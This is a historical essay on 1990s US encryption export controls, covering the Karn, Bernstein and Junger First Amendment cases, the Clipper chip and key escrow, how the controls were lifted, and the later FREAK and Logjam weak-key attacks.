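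The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, and a grand jury in California heard evidence. Other people had put the program on computers in the United States that foreigners could connect to, but Zimmermann had not mailed a disk to anyone overseas. No court had decided whether making the program available this way was an export or, if it was, who had exported it. In January 1996, after Zimmermann had spent three years at risk of prison, federal prosecutors announced that they would not charge anyone. They gave no reasons, and the legal question remained unresolved.

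Meanwhile, his supporters found a way to send the program abroad openly. In 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The export rules did not cover books, so a foreigner could buy a copy, scan it and have a working program. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a later version, which ran to several thousand pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned the books, corrected the errors and released an international edition.

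### A book and a disk

Philip Karn, an engineer in San Diego, made the government explain why it treated paper and disks differently. On 12 February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Part Five consisted of source code for several ciphers. The department answered within three weeks that the book was outside its jurisdiction, but that this did not apply to two disks that readers could order from Schneier.

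A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the code from Part Five. In May the department told him that the disk was a "defense article" in the same category of the Munitions List as cryptographic devices. He appealed twice. Thomas McNamara, an assistant secretary of state, rejected the second appeal in June 1995, fifteen months after the original request.

ITAR exempted information in the public domain, and Karn thought this covered a disk that merely repeated a published book. The U.S. Department of State (1995) replied in a letter from McNamara that the exemption applied only to "technical data", and that cryptographic software was a defence article instead. The department required a licence for it "not because it contains 'information,' but because it can function to encrypt communications". McNamara dismissed the Justice Department's earlier opinions on ITAR and free speech, including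 one from 1978, because they dealt with technical data.

The government developed the argument in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief it filed later in Karn's lawsuit. A computer cannot run most source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. But compilers were easy to get and worked in seconds, so someone who had the disk could encrypt files without understanding the code. Some programming languages did not need this step.

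Karn's lawyers answered that the book and the disk did not differ significantly in function. Before either could be used to encrypt anything, the reader of the book had to type or scan the code, and the owner of the disk had to compile it. The government conceded that printed code might eventually be used to encrypt messages. It answered the argument that such code was already on the internet by saying that unlimited exports of encryption software, including ready-made products like Karn's disk, would obviously be a far greater threat.

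The disk would certainly have saved a single user some work. The code ran to about 115 pages, which would take about 19 hours to type at ten minutes a page. That delay might deter a casual user, but not a foreign intelligence service, the kind of target the government said it had in mind. In any case, only one person had to do the typing. According to Karn's *Amended Complaint*, foreign internet sites already offered several of the programs.

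The rule makes more sense as a way to keep encryption inconvenient. Most people encrypt only when a product does it for them, and the NSA benefited from every foreign target who didn't encrypt. But a control on finished products could have had the same effect without covering a disk of textbook examples.

The Commerce Department, which took over the licensing of most encryption at the end of 1996, kept the exemption for printed code. It said it was considering whether to control print that was easy to scan, but it never imposed such controls. Controlling printed code would have meant licensing books, the kind of prior restraint that the government's lawyers had warned against in 1978.

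### Karn v. Department of State

Karn sued in September 1995. He argued that the department's decision was arbitrary, that it violated the First Amendment, and that treating the disk differently from the book denied him due process. In March 1996 Judge Charles Richey ruled against him on every point (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996).

Karn's claim that the government had acted arbitrarily failed because the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR, barred courts from reviewing which items the government designated as defence articles. Karn argued that the bar covered only the wording of the Munitions List, so courts could still review a decision that a particular disk fell under it. Richey called that reading "strained and unreasonable" because it would let every exporter who disliked a decision go to court.

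Both sides agreed that the Act could not bar a constitutional claim. Richey assumed, without deciding, that source code and the programmer's comments in it were protected speech. In his view, the outcome depended on why the government was regulating the code. A rule aimed at the ideas someone expresses is presumptively invalid, but a rule with some other aim has to pass an easier test, which the Supreme Court had used in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to uphold a ban on burning draft cards. The rule must be within the government's power, further an important interest, and restrict speech no more than necessary.

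The government said it wanted to stop foreign targets from encrypting their messages and was not concerned with what the code taught its readers. Richey accepted this as a neutral aim, because Karn had offered no evidence of bad faith, and found that the rule passed the test. Karn objected that the ciphers were either already available abroad or weak enough for the NSA to break. Richey treated this as a dispute over foreign policy and wrote, "The Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision."

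The weakest part of the ruling is Richey's refusal to examine whether the restriction furthered its purpose, which meant largely taking the government's word for it. That question is part of the *O'Brien* test, and if the code was freely available abroad, restricting Karn's disk may have achieved nothing. Richey did observe that without controls, more cryptographic products would be available to foreign targets. That is probably true, but it does not show that one more copy of the same code would matter.

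Richey rejected Karn's due process claim because the government's distinction between the book and the disk only had to be rational, and Karn had admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort. Richey did not say whether the government could have controlled the book too, since it had not tried to.

Karn appealed, but the rules changed before the appeals court decided the case. On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of control over most encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In the order, he said that the government controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity" and that foreign availability was no reason to lift the controls. Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court in a two-paragraph judgment, *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), and declined to rule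 on the constitutional issues. The new rules rested on a different statute, which did not bar judicial review, so Karn could again pursue his claim of arbitrariness.

Karn then had to ask the Commerce Department about the same disk, and in August 1997 it gave him the same answer. The government told the court that the new regulations were "in substance, precisely the same" as the old ones. The rules later changed again, and Karn's case was over by the summer of 2000 without the appeals court ever ruling on whether his disk was protected speech.

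### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein devised a cipher called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and asked the State Department whether he could publish them. The department said he needed a licence for both, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he had sued. He told the court that he was not free to teach Snuffle, present it at conferences or post it to online discussion groups.

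The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a summary with the court's list of filings, dates the lawsuit to 21 February 1995. In April 1996, three weeks after Karn lost, Judge Marilyn Patel refused to dismiss the case and ruled for the first time that source code was speech under the First Amendment.

In July 1996, Bernstein's lawyers filed supporting declarations by Zimmermann, Schneier, the MIT computer scientist Harold Abelson, and Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who had founded the main online archive for physics papers. According to EFF, when the case reached the appeals court, a group that included the company RSA Data Security and former intelligence managers argued that the controls harmed national security by weakening computer security at home and encouraging foreigners to write good encryption software.

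Judge Patel heard the main arguments in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* on 20 September 1996. Eight weeks later, while she was still considering her decision, the President ordered that regulation of encryption be moved to the Commerce Department. Patel (1996) held on 9 December that ITAR's licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint as applied to encryption software.

Patel objected mainly to the procedure, as Pierce had in 1984. Officials had too much discretion and no firm deadline, and speakers who were refused a licence had no right to judicial review. Patel therefore treated the bar on review, which had defeated Karn's claim of arbitrariness, as a reason to rule for Bernstein.

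The two judges also disagreed less about whether code is speech than their results suggest, because Richey was willing to assume that it was. Patel asked whether officials could make someone wait for permission to speak, while Richey asked only whether the government had a good enough reason, unrelated to the ideas expressed, for its controls. A court that asks Richey's question will usually side with the government in a national security case, even if it thinks code is fully protected speech.

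By December, however, the rules that Patel had struck down no longer applied to encryption. Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the Commerce Department's version, and won again on 25 August 1997. The Commerce rules generally exempted software that was already public, but not encryption software, and Patel held that singling it out was unconstitutional. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she said that exempting print and not electronic text "makes little or no sense and is untenable".

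This time she issued an injunction barring the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later she suspended it while the government appealed, and on 22 September the appeals court suspended all the relief Bernstein had won, without explanation.

The appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, heard the case in December 1997 and ruled for Bernstein by two to one on 6 May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the regulations operated as a system for licensing publications in advance. The majority found that this system burdened scientific expression, gave officials too much discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. They said their holding was narrow and that much software was probably not expressive. Judge Nelson dissented because he thought encryption source code was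 mainly a tool, and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The ruling's practical effect would have been much broader than its holding, because the majority also decided that it could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. The Justice Department pointed this out in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999). Although Bernstein's case was about academic publication, the ruling might also have ended the controls on ordinary commercial software if it had taken effect.

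The Ninth Circuit's May 1999 ruling never took effect. *Department of Justice Statement on Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Decision* (1999), issued the day after the ruling, said that the export rules "remain in full effect". The decision could not bind the government for at least 45 days, and the department asked for a rehearing on the 46th. On 30 September, Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) reported that a majority of the court's eligible judges had voted for a larger panel to rehear the case, and withdrew the May opinion.

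The larger panel never heard the case, because the Commerce Department issued new rules in January 2000 that allowed people to publish much more source code. On 11 April the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel.

### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He had written some short encryption programs to show his students how computers work, and wanted to put them on his website. Under the Commerce Department's rules, posting encryption software online was an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it, so Junger could break the law by posting his programs on a public website.

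In June 1997, with his lawsuit already under way, Junger asked the department to classify his programs and the first chapter of his textbook. It replied on 4 July that four of the five programs were controlled. He could export the chapter on paper, but would need a licence to export it electronically if it contained the controlled code. Karn had needed two separate requests to get the same distinction between paper and electronic copies, which Junger got in one reply about a single chapter.

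He did not apply for a licence, and he challenged the regulations as a whole rather than a particular refusal. In July 1998 the federal district court in Ohio ruled against him. According to Internet Library, a website that summarises cases about the internet, the court disagreed with Patel and found that encryption source code was not expressive enough to deserve protection. The university professors' association, the AAUP, supported his appeal with a brief arguing that the protection was clearest when scholars shared code for research.

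The appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed this decision on 4 April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) wrote for a unanimous panel that most people can't read a musical score, but musicians use scores to communicate, and the First Amendment protects music. He reasoned that programmers use source code in the same way, and that it is their most precise way to express ideas about cryptography. The panel held that code should not be denied protection because it also has a practical function.

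Martin left open whether Junger could post his programs. He said that a court should consider what code does when it decides how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech. Like Richey, he used the *O'Brien* test, but he required the government to prove more. It had to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the regulation would reduce them directly. The evidence so far did not settle these questions.

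The Commerce Department had changed its rules in January, after the judges heard the arguments, so the panel sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules and decide whether Junger could still challenge them as a whole.

The civil liberties lawyers on Junger's side announced the result as the first appeals court ruling that the First Amendment applies to code. A message on the politics and technology mailing list Politech (2000) corrected them the same month by pointing to the Bernstein ruling of the year before. That ruling had since been vacated, but Junger's survived. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger noted with some irony that his case was the leading precedent, even though he had lost in his first court and Bernstein had won in both of his.

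### Did the courts end the controls?

The dates below rule out the common claim that the courts, or Bernstein's victory in particular, ended the export controls on encryption. They don't rule out some influence. *First Amendment Freedoms*, a law-journal note on his case, claims that the 1999 ruling "helped propel to victory" the opponents of regulation.

| Ruling | Is source code speech? | Could the government require a licence? | What happened to the ruling |
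|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, district court, March 1996 | Assumed, not decided | Yes | Sent back in January 1997 after the rules moved to Commerce |
| Bernstein, district court, December 1996 | Yes | No, under the State Department's rules | Those rules no longer covered most encryption |
| Bernstein, district court, August 1997 | Yes | No, under the Commerce Department's rules | Injunction suspended within weeks |
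| Junger, district court, July 1998 | No, not expressive enough | Yes | Reversed in April 2000 |
| Bernstein, appeals court, May 1999 | Yes | No | Withdrawn in September 1999 |
| Junger, appeals court, April 2000 | Yes | Not decided | Stands |

The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000 without a court order requiring it to. At the time, Patel's injunction was suspended, the appeals court had withdrawn its opinion, and Junger had lost in the only court that had ruled on his case. He won his appeal three months after the change. The Supreme Court never heard any of the three cases.

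After the government lost the Bernstein case in May 1999, it asked for a rehearing, the court withdrew its opinion, and Bernstein went on suing for another three years. Some later accounts get this slightly wrong. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court, but the government had no case to withdraw. They are right that the ruling is not binding. They think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights.

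The timing of the rule changes is a better argument for the courts' influence. The White House announced in September 1999 that it would lift most of the limits on encryption products, four months after the Bernstein ruling and in the same month that the court withdrew it. Officials knew they might lose the rehearing and that a loss could end the controls on all encryption products. Changing the rules first was a way to avoid that risk. The government had also changed the rules in November 1996, while Karn's appeal and Patel's decision were both pending, and said then that the substance stayed the same.

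This is circumstantial, because the government had other reasons to give way. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes a gradual loosening that began in 1996, under pressure from public interest groups and from software companies that expected to lose billions of dollars in foreign sales. It also points to growing evidence that strong encryption was already on sale abroad. These pressures would have existed without the lawsuits. The lawsuits may better explain why the new rules were so much easier on published source code, which hardly any company was selling but which Bernstein and Junger were suing over.

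### What the lawsuits achieved

On his website, cr.yp.to, Bernstein writes that before the larger panel could hear the case, "the government added a big exception to the regulations". The exception let people post publicly available source code as long as they sent the government a copy or a link by email. He still thought this was too great a burden and filed a new complaint in January 2002.

At a hearing that October, the government's lawyer, Anthony Coppolino, who had also defended the State Department against Karn, gave up several parts of the rules. He assured Patel that officials didn't want researchers at conferences "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". Commercial book publishers did not need licences either, he said. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case because of these assurances, without deciding whether the current rules were constitutional, and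 said that Bernstein could come back if the government made a concrete threat against him. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says he lacked standing, the legal right to sue. His website says the dispute was not ripe, meaning that it was too early for a court to decide.)

Bernstein said in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), a cr.yp.to press release about the dismissal, that he had won four court decisions against the earlier rules. He hoped the government would keep its promises and leave him alone, but said he would return to court if it began harassing researchers.

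The government lawyer's assurance protected researchers less than a ruling would have, because it covered only what officials intended to do, and a later administration could have changed course. It was still more than researchers had received in 1978, when the Justice Department concluded that ITAR was unconstitutional as applied to their own ideas but did not tell them. The lawsuits forced officials to defend the rules in public, in signed declarations that their opponents could answer, and that defence narrowed over the years. The government first claimed control over Bernstein's academic paper, but by 2002 it was telling the court that it did not want to hear about researchers' everyday work.

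The cases moved slowly. Bernstein was a student when he sued and a professor when the case ended more than eight years later, and Karn waited fifteen months for a final answer about one disk. Both depended on lawyers who charged them little or nothing. A software company with a product to ship could not have waited that long for a ruling, which may be one reason companies lobbied instead.

Bernstein returned to the subject in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), a post on the cr.yp.to blog replying to a talk by Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Whittaker had argued that the campaign for encryption helped bring about mass surveillance by companies, because it made online commerce and corporate databases secure enough to grow. Bernstein answered that both were growing quickly while the export controls were still in force, and that Amazon's sales had passed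 $1.6 billion by 1999, when most encrypted web connections used a weak form of RSA. He wrote that he had gone to court because he had concluded that the controls were contributing to attacks on computer users. No court ever ruled on that claim. The judges who sided with him did so because of how the government licensed speech, and those who sided with the government mostly declined to ask whether the controls worked.

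## Export limits on encryption products, the Clipper chip and the end of the controls

The lawsuits were about source code that hardly anyone was selling. The export rules mattered more to companies like Microsoft, Lotus and Netscape, which wanted to put encryption into programs that people bought for other reasons. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a limit on exports could affect almost any product they designed.

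### The 40-bit allowance

Until 1983, a company needed a separate State Department licence for every export of a cryptographic product. Officials then loosened the rules in small steps. In 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list if they used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, with keys no longer than 40 bits.

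Software companies benefited greatly from having a product on the Commerce list rather than the Munitions List. The National Academies explained in their 1996 report that the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once, and the company could then generally sell it abroad without asking again. For a product on the Munitions List, the company had to get approval first, officials had no deadline, and the company could not challenge a refusal in court.

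The allowance came with technical conditions. The program had to prevent users from changing the cipher or lengthening the key. If it used public-key cryptography to deliver its keys, the numbers used for that could be no longer than 512 bits, or about 155 digits. The State Department also sent the company test data and a key, and checked that the program encrypted the data correctly. It published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the regulations, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

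A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key, the length used in DES, has 65,536 times as many. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA took up a public challenge to decrypt an order form, with a made-up name and address, sent to Netscape's online shop with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the key in eight days after trying slightly more than half of the possible keys. In January 1996, a student at MIT did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and around 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key.

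In the National Academies' report, the committee said it could find no analysis supporting the choice of 40 bits, which it thought was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would allow the export of only those ciphers it could easily break. The committee replied that, on this reasoning, no exportable cipher could ever satisfy these sceptics. That is logically fair, but the sceptics were surely right about 40 bits, since a student could now break a key of that length.

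### A strong version at home and a weak one abroad

Netscape made two versions of its web browser. The one it sold in boxes in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys. Foreigners could download the version on the internet, so Netscape limited it to 40-bit keys. Downloading was much more convenient than buying a box, and many more Americans ended up with the weak version than with the strong one.

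Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not. Writing a second version of a product was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions cost a good deal more, so other companies made only the one they could export.

American law did not limit the encryption that people could sell or use inside the country. The export rules weakened domestic encryption anyway, and the FBI told the committee that the rules might well have slowed sales of encryption products at home. The government got some of the effect of a domestic limit without having to ask Congress for one.

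Companies also complained that they could not predict the government's decisions. Officials could refuse a licence for classified reasons they were not allowed to explain. The NSA usually dealt with a formal application in a few weeks, but only after a company had spent much longer negotiating with it about the product's design. Officials also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if users could plug in their own. One company removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including the identity checks that the rules allowed it to export. A multinational had trouble encrypting files at its support office in China because a Chinese company owned the site, and burglars apparently copied the files.

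A company could legally get around the export rules by selling a program without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which would add the encryption and resell the product from abroad.

### The police's problem

With a court order, American police could listen to a suspect's telephone calls, but they would hear only noise if ordinary telephones came with strong encryption. Officials could reasonably say that they were asking only for a way to keep using a power they already had. They also accepted that honest people needed better encryption than they were getting. According to the computing society ACM (1994), the White House described its plan as a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more secure while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement".

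In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to make sure the police could still tap their new digital networks. But the companies did not have to decrypt calls that customers had encrypted themselves.

### How the Clipper chip worked

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into telephones. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds copies of encryption keys so that the government can use them under legal process. According to Kehl and colleagues, the government itself was the third party in Clipper's design.

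1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government kept a copy in two parts, one at the standards agency NIST and one at the Treasury Department, so that neither could listen to calls by itself.
2. When two people spoke, their chips encrypted the call with an NSA cipher called Skipjack, using a key made for that call.
3. The chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, an extra piece of data from which the government could recover the key for the call.
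4. Police with legal authority to tap the line asked both agencies for their parts of the chip's permanent key, and used the two together to unlock the field and decrypt the call.

Skipjack was a strong cipher. The NSA kept its design secret, which renewed suspicions of a trapdoor, so the government let a few outside experts examine it. They found no shortcut for breaking it and estimated that it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did then. (Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer, so the estimate implies that the cost of computing halves every 18 months.) Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who took part in the review, became one of Clipper's main defenders. She thought escrow was a way to balance personal privacy against the needs of society.

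### Who opposed it, and why

NIST asked the public for comments and received 320, of which two were favourable. Many people did not trust the government to hold the keys. Whitfield Diffie argued that public-key cryptography had let people communicate without trusting a third party with their keys, and that escrow made them depend on one again. Computer companies disliked that the chip was expensive and available from only one supplier, and worried that it would not work with other products.

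Opponents also feared that the government would later ban encryption without escrow. Civil liberties groups, programmers and companies including Apple, IBM and Microsoft campaigned together, and one electronic petition collected more than 50,000 signatures. The government nevertheless adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. In a poll the next month, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

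Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal or terrorist would choose the one system whose keys the government held. This was probably the best objection, because a voluntary scheme only catches criminals who use it. Clipper's supporters could answer that most people, including careless criminals, use whatever encryption comes with their telephone. The government planned to buy large numbers of Clipper devices, hoping to make them the standard. But as Clipper came closer to being the default, it would seem less voluntary to people who didn't want it.

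In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, disclosed a flaw in the system. A user could get around the access field by trial and error and still encrypt calls with Skipjack, the government's strong cipher, without letting the government listen in.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's publication of the flaw the final death blow. It embarrassed the government, which had presented the chip as the work of its best engineers. But the flaw probably made little difference to what criminals could do, since anyone willing to take the trouble to exploit it could have used a different encryption product. Clipper was voluntary, so it needed willing buyers, and it had little support outside the government even before Blaze published. By January 1995, an analyst was calling it dead in the *Wall Street Journal*.

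Kenneth Dam, who chaired the National Academies' committee, later called Clipper an honest attempt to deal with some of the issues, but said one of its main effects had been to polarise people.

### Escrow in exchange for export licences

The government kept promoting escrow. In August 1995 it proposed to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits if they arranged for government-certified private agents to hold copies of the keys. This was a real concession, because a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. But to get relief from the unpopular export limits under the proposal, companies had to help the government carry out escrow, which was also unpopular.

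Few people wanted the bargain. Senator Conrad Burns called the third version of the plan "a swing and a miss" in May 1996. The US government asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of rich countries, to endorse escrow, but the organisation declined in 1997. The European Commission also rejected escrow that year, partly because it thought escrow would not work.

A group of cryptographers and security experts that included Diffie, Blaze and Ronald Rivest concluded that any key escrow system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than the same system without escrow. They also concluded that building one on the scale the police wanted was beyond the field's ability at the time. This was a more serious problem than the flaw Blaze had found in the Clipper chip. Engineers could have corrected that chip, but under any design, the government or company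 storing copies of everyone's keys would have to protect them from thieves.

### The 1996 report

In November 1993, Congress asked for an independent study of cryptography policy. The committee that wrote it had 16 members, including several executives, a retired NSA official and Martin Hellman. Thirteen of them had security clearances and received classified briefings.

The academics who negotiated with the NSA in 1980 had no clearances and had to accept on faith that public cryptography could be dangerous. The cleared members of the 1996 committee had heard the secret evidence and decided that its details were "not particularly relevant" to the larger policy questions. The committee published its whole report, with no classified annex. The agencies could no longer plausibly say that critics would agree with them if they knew what the agencies knew.

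The NRC report came out on 30 May 1996, and its recommendations were reposted the next day as *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996). It recommended that the government progressively relax export controls but not eliminate them. It also recommended making products with 56-bit DES easy to export and letting companies sell stronger products quickly to approved foreign customers. The committee wanted no law against any form of encryption inside the United States. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, it also wanted the government to raise the 56-bit limit over time and not to promote escrow aggressively yet.

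Kehl and colleagues describe these conclusions as overwhelmingly in favour of encryption. This is true of the domestic ones, but it leaves out the committee's calls for laws punishing the criminal use of encryption and for more money for research on countermeasures, which Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996) reported. The committee proposed relaxing the controls more slowly than they were later relaxed.

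### How the limits came off

On 1 October 1996, Vice President Al Gore announced that the government would relax the controls and stop treating commercial encryption as a munition. The President's order in November gave the Commerce Department control over most commercial encryption exports. But a company that wanted to export 56-bit products still had to submit a plan for key recovery, the government's new name for escrow. Financial firms got better terms. O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography* recounts that in June 1997 Microsoft and Netscape got permission to sell banks 128-bit products for use only in financial transactions.

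| Date | What a company could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | One of two approved ciphers |
| From late 1996 | 56-bit products | A plan for key recovery |
| June 1997 | 128-bit products from Microsoft and Netscape | Banks only, for financial transactions |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products | No key recovery plan |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | A technical review first |

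In September 1998 the government dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products. Two months earlier, the public had learned how cheaply someone could break keys of this length, when EFF's machine found one in 56 hours. The government had also allowed stronger encryption for insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

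The limits would have done more if every exporting country had applied them. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to change its provisions on cryptography. But Koops points out in *Crypto Law Survey* that each country had to put the changes into its own law before they had any effect. Nine months after the agreement, the United States announced that it would drop most of its own limits.

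That announcement came on 16 September 1999 and surprised many who had been campaigning for it. A month earlier, a government advisory group had recommended raising the key-length limit for mass-market products to 128 bits, but the White House removed the limit for retail products entirely. The Commerce Department published the rules on 14 January 2000, including the exception for source code that ended Bernstein's appeal. In July the government removed the licence requirement for sales to any customer in the European Union and several other countries.

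Some controls remained. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says that companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report some exports afterwards. The government could also still review sales to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern". A later Department of Commerce report describes the same three controls after further changes in June 2002. These controls let ordinary customers abroad buy strong encryption, while the government kept some watch on the buyers whom the NSA most wanted to overhear.

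### Why the government gave way

Companies said that foreign firms were already selling encryption products that American firms could not export. The security company Trusted Information Systems kept a count of encryption products worldwide, which reached 1,181 by 30 March 1996. At an earlier briefing, it had reported 450 foreign products to the National Academies' committee. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries.

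These numbers are weak evidence of what the products could do. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for hundreds of products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of them. The committee read some of the brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products. A British product recommended keys of at least six characters, drawn only from letters and digits, without distinguishing capitals. There are about 2.2 billion six-character keys of this kind, and a computer as fast as the MIT student's could try them all in 44 minutes. American products were not reliably better. An amateur reviewer got into files protected by four out of eight popular Macintosh programs in under two hours.

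Most of the foreign products were also separate security programs, which people had to find, install and remember to use. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA said they had found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. The surveys were therefore good evidence that a foreign government or a careful criminal could get encryption, and weaker evidence that American companies were already losing ordinary customers to foreign rivals.

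The estimates of lost sales were even less certain. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Any such estimate depends heavily on how its author defines the affected market. The committee had found that the market could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred million dollars a year, counting only security products, to the value of every product that might include encryption.

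The growth of online commerce probably did more to undermine the policy. From early on, the government had allowed banks to buy strong encryption abroad, because it wanted to protect the financial system and banks were then the main customers. This exception was easy to manage while money moved over private banking networks. Once shops and their customers began sending payment details over the internet, almost anyone could have a good reason to encrypt a financial message, and the government could no longer treat banks as a special case. The exceptions of 1997 and 1998 were attempts to keep up with this change.

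Companies also became better at lobbying. By the late 1990s the Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act, a House bill to lift most of the export controls, had 258 sponsors, 40 more than a majority. It never became law, but the White House could see that Congress or the courts, through the Bernstein case, might take the decision away from it. By changing the rules itself, the government could keep the reviews and the restrictions on sales to foreign governments, which a statute or court ruling might have removed.

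Lobbying seems to have determined when the controls ended. The companies had so much support because of online commerce, and foreign products gave them a good argument that became stronger every year.

### What did the controls achieve?

The National Academies' committee concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to help the government monitor and influence the products companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read fewer communications in the long run. It is therefore a bit unfair to say the controls failed just because strong encryption eventually spread.

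Supporters of the controls pointed out in 1996 that a large share of the world's intercepted traffic was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, because they had clearly reduced American sales, American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. Bernstein later wrote on the cr.yp.to blog that in the late 1990s, 95% of connections using SSL, the system that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, were limited to 512-bit RSA, the key size in the 1992 conditions.

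However, the committee observed that the major powers did not need American ciphers because they made their own, so the controls did not stop some of the NSA's most important targets from encrypting. It also noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, so lack of interest must have explained some of its rarity abroad.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the export rules had weakened American products too. The period after January 2000 is a better test. If the controls had been the main obstacle, everyday encryption should have spread quickly once they were gone. Bernstein cites reports from 2010 that connections to Facebook, which then had half a billion users, were still not encrypted. Apple announced that it would encrypt iPhones by default only in September 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance had made customers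 distrust American technology companies.

The controls therefore probably delayed strong encryption in browsers and office software by several years. They can't explain most of the fourteen years that followed, when companies were free to encrypt their customers' data and often didn't. (They may explain some of it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued at the time that the controls made it hard to agree on international standards for encryption, and standards are slow to change once everyone uses them.)

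Nobody outside the government can say how much useful intelligence the NSA gathered during the delay.

### The weak keys found in 2015

The controls harmed ordinary users even after they were lifted. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited the 512-bit RSA keys that companies had added to their software for export in the 1990s. Most engineers had stopped using these keys after 2000, but many had left the old code in place.

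When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a kind of encryption. An attacker who controlled part of the network between them could interfere with this exchange and make a vulnerable browser accept a 512-bit key, even though both sides could have used a much stronger one. By 2015 the attacker could factor a key of that size within hours, then read passwords and other private information. The flaw affected Android and Apple devices connecting to hundreds of thousands of websites, and perhaps millions.

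In May 2015 researchers announced a similar attack called Logjam, which also tricked the two sides into using short export-grade keys. Kehl and colleagues call both attacks a direct result of the decision to have separate domestic and export versions. They are mostly right, since there was little other reason to build a deliberately weak option into the web's security. But software companies deserve some of the blame for keeping that option for fifteen years after the controls ended.

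Officials in the 1990s weighed what the NSA could overhear against the sales that companies would lose. That calculation left out the people who would be using smartphones in 2015. Americans were as exposed as anyone else, because the software used in the United States also contained the weak encryption option.

### Whittaker and Bernstein on what the victory led to

Most histories treat the end of the controls as a victory for privacy. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, Whittaker (2024) accepts that it was a win but argues that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and put no limits on how companies could monitor their users. Two years later it ended the controls on encryption. Companies could then protect payments while collecting as much data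 about their customers as they liked.

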